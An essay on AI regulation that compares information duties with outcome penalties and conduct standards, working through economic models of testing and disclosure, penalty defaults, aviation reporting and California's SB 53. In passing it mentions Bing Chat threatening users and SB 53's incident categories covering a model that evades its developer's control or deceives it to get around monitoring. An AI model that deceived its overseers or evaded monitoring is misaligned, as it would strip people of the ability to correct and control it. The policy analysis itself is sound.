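# Enforcing disclosure, reporting and evaluation duties instead of safety outcomes for AI

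## What it means to punish missing information instead of harm

Governments can penalize an AI company when its product causes harm, when it skips a precaution, or when it fails to find out and report what its product can do. Several recent laws rely mainly on the third kind of penalty. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules on transparency and incident reporting. The rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rationale is that lawmakers can't write a safety standard for a hazard no one has found, so the law should first require companies to look for hazards and report them.

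Suppose a company finishes training a model and, before releasing it, lets its engineers use it to write code. One of them notices that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. Nobody trained it to do this, and none of the company's planned tests covered it. No plant has been attacked, and nobody outside the company knows what the model can do. This setting is realistic. Developers increasingly use powerful models internally, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of that use as limited.

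An outcome penalty is a sanction for harm, or for a product that falls short of a set safety level. Under such a rule, the company would owe a penalty only if someone used the model to poison a water supply, or if a statute already capped this particular ability, which is unlikely because nobody expected the model to have it. A conduct standard requires particular precautions, such as keeping the model on isolated servers, whether or not harm follows. A company that takes every listed precaution complies, even if none of them concerns water plants.

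An information duty is a legal duty to test, record, report, publish or give access, whatever the result shows. If a company's staff find a danger in a model, investigate it and tell the regulator in time, the company has complied, even though this does not make the model any safer. Withholding the finding puts the company in breach, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

| What happens | Outcome penalty? | Conduct standard breached? | Information duty breached? |
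| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company reports at once and takes every listed precaution; no attack follows | No | No | No |
| Company hides the finding but takes every listed precaution; no attack follows | No | No | Yes |
| Company reports at once but skips a listed precaution; no attack follows | No | Yes | No |
| Company reports at once and takes every listed precaution; a thief uses the model in an attack anyway | Yes, unless the rule also requires fault | No | No |

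A law that imposes only information duties does not punish a company that reports honestly, even if disaster follows. Most of the argument over the strategy is about whether that is acceptable. In practice, ordinary accident law may still apply. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) distinguishes strict liability, under which an injurer always pays for the harm it causes, from negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Negligence, the dominant form, therefore combines a penalty for outcomes with a standard of conduct.

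*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) instead separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, as are information duties in general. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a hybrid called management-based regulation, in which firms must evaluate their own risks and plan how to handle them. This combines a duty to evaluate with a conduct standard that the firm largely writes for itself.

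### The duties and the ways to breach them

Incident reporting starts with an event, such as an injury or the theft of a model. A duty to evaluate and disclose starts with a model or a date, and requires the developer to test for named dangers and hand over the results, good or bad. A capability notice reports the discovery that a model has reached, or is about to reach, a more dangerous level of ability.

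Only the capability notice fits the water-plant case neatly, because no incident has occurred and a testing duty tied to release would not yet apply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) sketch how such a notice might work. At regular intervals, a large developer would disclose whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous propensities in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests it had used. Between those dates, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. Tying the duty to the company avoids a legal fight over what counts as a "new" model, but leaves open how large a gain must be to count as substantial.

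A developer can breach these duties by failing to look for problems, or by reporting them late, falsely or not at all. Failure to report is the familiar case. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users. Microsoft patched the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Under a reporting duty that covered events without injury, this failure to report could have been an offence.

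Whether a report is late depends on when the reporting period starts. If it starts only when managers conclude that an incident has happened, a company can delay the deadline by investigating slowly. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposes in a framework for legislators that companies report within 15 days of discovering either an incident or facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has happened. A company with such facts could not then delay the deadline by declining to conclude that there was an incident.

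False statements are easier to define than the other breaches. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic asked lawmakers to make it explicitly illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own published safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. This was partly so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who expose such lies.

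Failure to test is the hardest breach to police, because a company that never ran a test has no result to conceal. A regulator can fine the company only if the law already required that test, or at least a serious search for the information. Someone therefore still has to set a standard for adequate evaluation, though that is easier than deciding how safe a model must be. Disclosure duties can also give companies more reason to stay ignorant. Lawyers and economists have proposed remedies such as the penalty default, a harsh rule that applies unless a party discloses information.

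### Why unknown hazards favour information duties

The company in the example knows about the water plants and the state does not, which is a normal gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any dangerous properties to arise during training, when even the developer struggles to measure them. They add that, disturbing as it may be, the public will have to rely on large developers for knowledge of these risks for the foreseeable future.

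A company's superior knowledge of its own risks is, on its own, an argument for outcome penalties. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, an accident has probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and the accident does harm *h*. Society wants to minimize *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the company bears exactly that sum, so it chooses the right amount of care, and, as Shavell points out, a court needs only to observe the harm. A court judging negligence has to work out the right level of care, and it generally needs to know *p(x)* to do so. A legislature writing a conduct standard faces the same problem and cannot solve it for a hazard nobody has found.

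Strict liability fails for a different reason. A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm is worth $50 billion and an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that cuts the chance of the attack by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the firm, so the firm will not spend more than that on it. The firm may also expect not to be sued at all. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers both failures. Regulators know too little about the risk, and liability deters less when a firm might not be sued or might not pay in full. His model generally favours using regulation and liability together. Information duties give regulators the knowledge they lack, and a regulator can collect a fine for a missing report from a solvent company long before any disaster.

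A good record can be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues name that record as one reason why engineers neglected warnings before the final flight. A duty to report known faults could have applied to all nine earlier missions, before there was a bad outcome to penalize.

The other difficulty is that measures of AI go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement to the time it spent "thinking" about each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, though it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Information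 duties also need a threshold, which can fail in the same way, so they would base it on a company's spending, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But a badly drawn reporting rule mostly produces unnecessary paperwork or a gap in the record, while a badly drawn safety rule can block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

### An early proposal for AI

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) gave an early and fairly complete statement of the idea in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The group, which included researchers from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, wanted reporting to make the people concerned aware of risks, push developers towards better safety practice, and give policymakers the information they need to regulate well. To show the need for it, they pointed out that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address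 foundation models. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems, leaving out anticipated risks and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

The proposal works mainly by sending different information to different groups. Details of how a developer builds and uses its models, including current and upcoming training runs, would go only to government. Descriptions of safeguards and information about risks and harms, including test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, would go to government, other participating developers and independent experts. An appendix on cybersecurity lists evidence that a system can discover and exploit vulnerabilities among the items to share with all three groups, so the company's competitors would learn of the water-plant finding but not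 how the company trained the model.

Competitors would receive this information only if they contributed reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity, and it gives developers a reason to join even without a law. Other companies could also receive some reports without the developer's name, though government would normally see it. A technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercially valuable capability, and the proposal does not specify who should see it. The proposal also does not set a deadline for reports.

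The scheme could run on voluntary commitments or under regulation. In the regulatory version, Kolt and colleagues would combine a safe harbour, which protects companies from legal liability arising from their participation, with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. This is an example of the information strategy because it penalises companies for reporting falsely, not for reporting bad news. They concede that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and that government bodies may lack the capacity to protect or act on the information they receive. The paper proposes a design but does not test whether it works.

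### Information first, or information only

People use the same arguments to support two different claims. The modest claim is that information duties should be imposed now and safety rules written later, when the information shows what they should contain. The strong claim is that information duties are enough without safety rules.

Most of the published support is for the modest claim. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later decisions. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that limited scientific evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They respond to the worry that disclosure is a slippery slope towards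 heavier regulation by arguing that policymakers would adopt any heavier rules because they found the evidence persuasive.

The modest claim is weak on the word "later", because its defenders should explain when the evidence would be sufficient and rarely do so in advance. Casper and colleagues themselves recount how tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and a government could use a reporting law as the same sort of excuse.

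Anthropic's change of position shows the second step in progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that the company backed transparency laws while it was unclear what form the risks would take. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived, citing above all the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and he called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has a stake in these rules because it would be subject to them, but the shift is what the modest claim predicts.

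The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay keeps civil penalties for failing to evaluate, publish or report. Its options for a stronger regime include fines for deploying models with inadequately mitigated risks. Four violations could make such remedies available. Three concern information: missing reports, an unsuitable evaluator, or an evaluator without enough time or access. The fourth is a finding of significant catastrophic risk, which must come from the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation. One suggested safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the danger. Even the penalty aimed at outcomes would then depend on the information duties, and developers would have a new reason to write reassuring reports.

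None of these works defends the strong claim outright. The best case for it is that published information changes behaviour without further orders from the state, because customers leave, investors sell and reputations suffer. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) sets out that theory and rejects it for frontier AI. The post argues that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, that nutrition labels have not solved obesity, and that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards. These examples do not show that disclosure achieved nothing, but the objection that it is not enough by itself is still a good one. If the company in the water-plant case reports promptly and then releases the model anyway, someone must have the will and the legal power to respond. A legislature that passes the information duties and never returns to the subject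 has adopted the strong claim in practice, even if it did not intend to.

The AI laws are too new to settle the dispute. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Such a short record may show whether companies file their reports, but it provides little evidence about whether regulators will still read and check them and collect the fines in ten years. Industries with a longer history of such duties, including chemicals, medicines and nuclear power, provide better evidence of that.

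## When a firm will test and report, and when it prefers not to know

A duty to report covers only what a company knows, and companies mostly decide for themselves how hard to look for problems. A company may prefer not to know about a problem if the knowledge would hurt it. The law therefore has to give companies an incentive both to run tests and to report bad results.

In an invented example, a test costs a firm $1 million. The test has an 80% chance of a good result, which the firm can advertise and earn $3 million from. It has a 20% chance of a bad result, which, once public, costs the firm $20 million through lost customers, lawsuits and delay. If the firm publishes nothing, it gains and loses nothing.

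If the law allows silence, and nobody treats silence as bad news, the firm will publish good results and withhold bad ones. The expected value of testing is then 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, so the firm tests. If the law requires the firm to publish every result, the expected value falls to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −2.6, and the firm does not test. The disclosure duty then deprives the public of the good results without revealing any bad ones.

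### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents a general model of when firms test and disclose. Each firm sells a different product and does not know its expected harm, *h*. It can learn *h* by paying a cost, which differs between firms and which the government cannot observe. Customers know how risks are distributed across products, but when a firm discloses nothing, they cannot tell whether it tested. A firm that discloses can prove its result, for instance by having a reputable outside body vouch for it. The analysis starts with the case where firms are not liable for the harm they cause.

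If *π(h)* is the firm's profit when customers believe the harm is *h*, and *E* is an average over the possible values, then a test under compulsory disclosure is worth *E[π(h)] − π(E[h])* to the firm. This is its average profit when everyone learns the truth, minus its profit when everyone works from the average risk. The test is worth more under voluntary disclosure, because a firm with a bad result can keep quiet, and because customers become suspicious of quiet firms, so a firm that never tests earns less than it would if customers assumed it simply didn't know the harm. If customers in the example mark down every silent firm by 2, a firm that skips the test loses 2, while a firm that tests expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 1. Testing is then worth 3 more than not testing, up from 1.4.

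In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers' suspicion of silent firms forces out only some of the information, because some of those firms do not know their risk. These firms are safer on average than the ones with something to hide, so customers do not assume the worst about silence. If every firm knew its risk, the safest of the silent firms would disclose to escape the group, then the next safest, until only the worst remained.

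Firms reveal more of what they already know when disclosure is compulsory, but more firms learn their products' risks when it is voluntary. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple way to tell which. However, the extra information that firms reveal under the voluntary rule is all favourable, and the gain comes from customers buying more of the products that turn out to be safe. That is a weak reason to allow silence when the law is meant to uncover dangers such as the water-plant capability. A better reason would be that a developer who finds a danger privately might fix it, but the model does not include this possibility, because firms choose their level of care before they learn the risk.

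My invented firm is also worse off than the firms in the model. There, a free test always benefits the firm, even under compulsory disclosure, because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. In my example, the firm would lose 1.6 even if the test were free, because a bad result hurts it more than a fair correction in its customers' opinion would, perhaps by setting off an investigation or delaying a launch. That seems plausible for frontier AI, but it is an assumption.

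Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, so customers expect full compensation and need not worry about the risk. Disclosure then has no effect on sales, and it makes no difference whether the law requires it. The firm still has a reason to test, because it will have to pay *h* itself and needs to know *h* to set a price. Under negligence the original problem returns, because a firm that takes the care courts require owes nothing and its customers bear the remaining risk.

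This equivalence holds only if victims are always compensated, which doesn't happen for the largest harms. A firm worth $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so it would pay nothing to find out which is more likely. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the people at risk are the customers. The people who drink the water in the earlier example never bought an AI model, and the businesses that bought one may not care much about a danger to strangers.

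### What a duty to test adds

The obvious fix is to require firms to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose everything, since the duty could no longer discourage testing. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do this, and the existing rules they cite require only limited testing. US rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not find out whether the smoke is toxic. A duty to run named tests covers only the hazards that someone thought of, and in the water-plant case none of the planned tests would have found the problem.

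For a test that the law does name, the fine can be fairly small. The firm in the example loses 2.6 by testing and publishing. If the regulator catches half the firms that skip the test, a fine above 5.2 is enough, because the expected fine is then more than 2.6.

Hiding a bad result is much harder to deter. The firm saves 20 by keeping quiet, so if the chance of being caught is only 10%, the fine must exceed 200. (If getting caught also makes the result public, the firm loses the 20 as well, and a fine above 180 is enough.) The two fines differ so much because a regulator can ask to see the file for a required test but can't easily tell a hidden result from no result.

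Now suppose the law punishes hiding but does not require testing, again with a 10% chance of detection. With a fine below 70, the firm tests and hides any bad result. At 70, the expected punishment for hiding cancels the value of the test, and above that the firm stops testing. Raising the fine past 200 achieves nothing more, because the firm still has no test results to hide. No fine for concealment alone gets this firm to publish a bad result. That also takes a duty to test, or some other disadvantage to staying ignorant. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has made a similar complaint about the law on toxic chemicals.

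### Making silence itself expensive

Another approach comes from contract law. In their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" for a rule that fills a gap in a contract with terms that at least one side would dislike. Their main example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A miller's crankshaft had broken, the shipper delivered the replacement late, and the miller sued for the profits he had lost while the mill stood idle. The court refused to award them because the shipper had not known that a delay would be so costly. Under that rule, a customer with unusually large potential losses has to mention them in advance or bear them himself, so the shipper does not have to guess which customers have them.

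*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applies the idea to how the state regulates polluters. The law sets a harsh background rule and lets a firm escape it by getting an acceptable alternative approved. To win approval, the firm has to disclose what it knows and may also have to produce information that nobody yet has. The second effect is the valuable one where the problem is wilful ignorance.

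His leading example is Proposition 65, which California's voters adopted in 1986. A business with ten or more employees must give "clear and reasonable warning" before it exposes anyone to a chemical on the state's list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Each violation can cost up to $2,500 a day, and both public prosecutors and private citizens can sue. To defend itself, a business must prove that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for cancer means at most one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. In one case over mercury in fillings, the court required dentists to prove safety even though the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of medical harm.

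For a factory, the uncertainty may be worse than the fine. Its managers have to work out who breathes its emissions, how much they breathe, and whether a newspaper notice or a mass mailing would be an adequate warning. A jury may later disagree with them. But if a state agency sets a numerical exposure limit for a chemical, a business that stays below it is safe from lawsuits. Industry therefore wants the agency to set limits and has a reason to supply the toxicity data the agency needs. Under ordinary regulation, industry has a reason to withhold data, because the agency must prove its case before it can act and the data may help it do so.

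Karkkainen reports that California had set nearly 300 such limits by the time he wrote, faster and more cheaply than conventional regulation had. Manufacturers took lead out of taps, ceramics and wine-bottle caps to avoid printing warnings. One of the people who drafted the measure credited it with an 85% fall in air emissions of listed carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. I would put more weight on the 300 limits than on the emissions figures, because a federal emissions register and other rules were also reducing pollution. Critics thought the measure draconian, and attempts to copy it failed in at least five other states.

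A bare reporting duty has no such background rule. An AI company that says nothing about a dangerous model can keep using it and risks only a fine if somebody finds out. A penalty default might, for example, bar a company from using a new model internally until it had filed its test results.

In the numerical example, suppose the law puts a burden worth 25 on every firm that has not filed a result. A firm that skips the test is certain to bear the 25, so it prefers to test, publish whatever it finds and lose 2.6. A firm with a bad result also publishes, because it loses only 20 by doing so. A fine had to exceed 200 to deter concealment because the regulator first had to discover the hidden result, whereas here it only has to notice that the firm has not filed one.

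The burden must be heavy enough to make the firm report a bad result. At 10, the firm would still test, but it would keep a bad result quiet and accept the burden. Barry Adler raised a version of this objection in contract law, arguing in *Hadley reprise* that parties with private information may stay silent together and accept the penalty default. His critics replied that this is neither inevitable nor necessarily common, and he agreed. In a 2006 symposium, FSU Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, the legal scholar Eric Posner argued that contract law contains no penalty defaults, and the economist Eric Maskin questioned the theory behind them. Ayres defended their existence and usefulness. Proposition 65 would still be a good example of the mechanism even if Posner were right about contracts.

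Firms may also not believe the threat. Karkkainen's own examples are mixed. The US Endangered Species Act bans destroying a protected animal's habitat, but since 1982 landowners have been able to get permits if they produce a conservation plan. For years few applied, partly because enforcement was patchy and someone who built quietly would probably get away with it. That changed when the Clinton administration used the California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, to threaten development across three fast-growing counties. By September 2001, landowners and officials had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. The Clean Air Act makes a similar threat, since the federal government must write a pollution plan for any state that fails to produce a good one. But critics say the federal agency lacks the staff and money to write many plans, which weakens the threat in practice. They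 also say it judges the states' plans mainly on the states' own data.

Congress has also used a default to push a regulator to act. In 1984, after a decade of inaction on hazardous waste, it set dates on which disposal on land would become illegal unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. The agency met every deadline, and waste companies had good reason to help it with data. A reporting law for AI that postpones safety rules could reduce the risk that they might never be written by setting a date on which a crude and unpopular rule takes effect unless the regulator has written a better one.

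An information duty can be so burdensome that it acts as a penalty. US federal agencies must write a full environmental impact statement for any project with significant effects. These statements are so slow and expensive to produce that agencies often redesign projects to keep their effects below that threshold. Karkkainen counts this as an accidental success, but the agency never produces the full statement, the law does not clearly require it to carry out the changes it promised, and usually nobody checks. An AI developer might likewise stay just under the threshold that triggers a very demanding reporting rule.

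A firm can still lie about its results. In the example, a false good result would earn the firm 3 and save it 20, so with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty for a false filing would have to exceed 230 to deter lying. A penalty default solves the problem of firms filing nothing, but the state still has to check what they file.

### Discounts for those who confess

The law can also encourage reporting by reducing the sanction for offenders who confess, rather than increasing it for those who stay silent. Hit-and-run laws already do this, since a driver who reports an accident is in less trouble than one who flees. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, calculate how large the reduction should be. Suppose the authority detects an offence with probability *p* and then imposes a sanction *s*, but imposes *r* instead if the offender confesses.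 He will confess only if *r* is no more than *ps*, the punishment he expects if he keeps quiet. With a 10% chance of detection and a sanction of 100, the sanction for confessing can be at most 10, a 90% reduction.

If *r* equals *ps*, an offender pays as much on average as before, so the discount does not weaken deterrence. The state saves money because it need not investigate people who have confessed. Early reports can also limit the damage, as with a toxic spill. Kaplow and Shavell thought that many offenders stay silent partly because real discounts were often far too small given the odds of detection, and partly because some offenders do not know they have broken a rule.

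The discount should also depend on when the firm confesses. It should be large when the authorities have little evidence, because a confession is then very useful to them, and small when they have nearly solved the case.

A discount can reduce only the part of the loss that the state controls. Suppose a bad result costs the firm 20, as in the example, of which 15 is fines and other legal penalties and 5 is lost business. A safe harbour that waives the 15 leaves a loss of 5, and the fine needed to deter hiding falls from 200 to 50. Testing also becomes worthwhile again, even with compulsory disclosure, because its expected profit is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0.4. If the split were reversed, with 15 in lost business, testing would lose money even with the safe harbour.

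If a firm is completely forgiven for any violation it reports, though, it can break the rule on purpose, report it, and keep the profit. A safe harbour therefore needs exclusions.

### How aviation protects people who report

The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and punishes pilots, set up the programme in April 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else. Reports may describe something that went wrong or something that might go wrong, including near misses.

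NASA first screens each report for crimes and accidents. If it finds neither, it removes anything that could identify the people involved and sends the reporter back a time-stamped slip with his or her name on it, keeping no copy. It alerts the FAA promptly to urgent hazards, without names. The FAA promises not to ask for identities. A federal regulation also forbids it to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of crime or accident.

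The slip matters if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for instance because a controller saw it on radar. The FAA can then still record a violation, but it waives the fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence if the pilot meets several conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or have shown that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. And the pilot must prove that he or she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known of it. (NASA's own summary simply counts 10 days from the event.)

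| What the person reports | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| An honest mistake that the FAA does not otherwise know about | NASA removes the name, and the FAA cannot use the report for enforcement |
| An honest mistake that the FAA learns of elsewhere | The FAA may record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets the conditions |
| A deliberate violation, short of a crime, that the FAA learns of elsewhere | The FAA cannot use the report, but the pilot faces the full sanction |
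| A crime or an accident | NASA passes on the report with the name attached |

Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms, and the scheme does not replace any report that other rules require.

Companies can get similar treatment, under tighter conditions. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) describes a policy of not taking enforcement action when a company detects its own violation, discloses it and promptly corrects it. According to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023), an article in an aviation trade publication, the violation must appear inadvertent, the company must act at once and then develop a comprehensive fix, and repeat violations get extra review. For breaches of the drug and alcohol testing rules, according to AIN (2018), the FAA rejects disclosures of anything that came to light during an investigation, in anticipation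 of one, or in connection with an accident. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's point about timing, because by then the FAA would probably have found the information anyway.

The scheme has lasted for half a century, and the FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. That is decent evidence that a safe harbour can work as an institution, although it does not show how many accidents the reports have prevented. I am less sure how much of this carries over to AI. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is admitting a small slip and can easily stay anonymous among a great many pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the details of a report might identify the company even with its name removed. The stakes could also be much higher, because a finding about a model may threaten the product itself. And a company that discovers an unexpected capability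 has usually broken no rule, so there may be no sanction to waive. It fears delay or lost business, and a safe harbour helps least with those.

### Whether fines for silence escape the limits of liability

Fines for missing reports partly avoid the problem of firms that cannot pay for a catastrophe. A penalty for the outcome has to match the harm, which may be $1 trillion, whereas the expected fine for not reporting only has to exceed what the firm gains by withholding the report. If that gain is $2 billion and the chance of detection is 10%, a fine above $20 billion is enough, and a firm worth $50 billion can pay it.

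But the firm's wealth still limits how large a fine can be. Kaplow and Shavell include such a limit in their model, where the maximum sanction can represent everything the offender owns. If the firm owns $50 billion when the regulator catches it, and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is at most $5 billion. The firm will hide anything that would cost it more than that to disclose. Actual statutes cap fines far below that limit. Proposition 65's maximum of $2,500 a day comes to about $0.9 million a year for each violation, and it deters firms mainly because violations can multiply.

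Breaches of information duties may be harder to detect than the harms that outcome penalties punish. People are likely to notice a poisoned water supply, even if it takes a long time to prove who was responsible, but they can easily miss a test result that never left the company. If the chance of detection fell from 10% to 1%, the fine needed to deter a firm from hiding a bad result in the small example would rise from 200 to 2,000. In theory a state can make up for weak detection with bigger fines, but only until the fine takes everything the firm has. After that it has to raise the chance of detection through audits, access to company records or protection for whistleblowers, and each doubling of that chance halves the fine required.

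Competition increases what a company gains by not reporting. Suppose that reporting a dangerous capability would delay a launch and cost the $50 billion company a lead worth $10 billion. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion, twice what the company owns. No fine the company could pay would deter it unless the chance of detection were above 20%. The company may also expect to pay any fine later, from the profits of winning, and so treat it as a cost of entering the race. And a company that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind has little to lose by hiding the result.

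Sanctions other than fines aren't limited by what a company can pay. Kaplow and Shavell consider prison, since an executive can still be imprisoned when the company has run out of money. In their basic model, nobody serves the term threatened for silence, because everyone who has done wrong prefers to confess. Those who confess may still go to prison, for a shorter term, if the largest possible fine is less than the punishment they could have expected by keeping quiet. When the model allows for mistakes by investigators, the only people punished for failing to confess are innocent, which is a good reason to be careful with severe penalties for silence.

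Alternatively, a penalty default could withhold permission to use or release the model. The company would then lose the lead it hoped to gain by staying silent, so the penalty would be larger when the lead is worth more, and the regulator would not have to estimate that value. But the regulator must be willing to stop a valuable product because a report is missing, perhaps while foreign competitors carry on. If companies doubt that it will, they can discount the threat, as landowners discounted the habitat rules before the gnatcatcher case.

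## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

Before settling on information duties, California's legislature passed a much harsher bill in 2024, SB 1047, which covered models that cost over $100 million to train. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on the later bill, before training began a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It would then have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, take reasonable measures against that, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The penalty for a model that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

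SB 1047 therefore combined information duties with conduct standards and outcome penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors". He therefore accepted safety rules in principle but thought the evidence did not yet support these ones.

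To gather that evidence, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. The report cited tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer, and argued that AI developers likewise know the most about their own models' risks. It suggested compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and it supported outside evaluation and broader protection for whistleblowers. It also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

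SB 53 was meant to put the report into law, but amendments weakened it. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a stricter version, with yearly outside audits from 2030. Developers would have had to report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if nobody was hurt. They would also have had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use and, if a release posed a catastrophic risk, explain why they were going ahead. By September, amendments had removed all these requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Despite the report's warning, they also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it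 as a blueprint for other states.

### What developers have to produce

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

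Those duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
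- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The main document is a safety framework, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework". A large developer must write, publish and comply with one. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The act does not set the thresholds or safeguards. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

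A developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time the model is released. A smaller developer's report needs little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

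Models that a company uses only internally get no public report. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

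- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

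The act leaves out most near misses because only deception by a model can count as a reportable incident before anyone has been harmed. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has since tested this limit.

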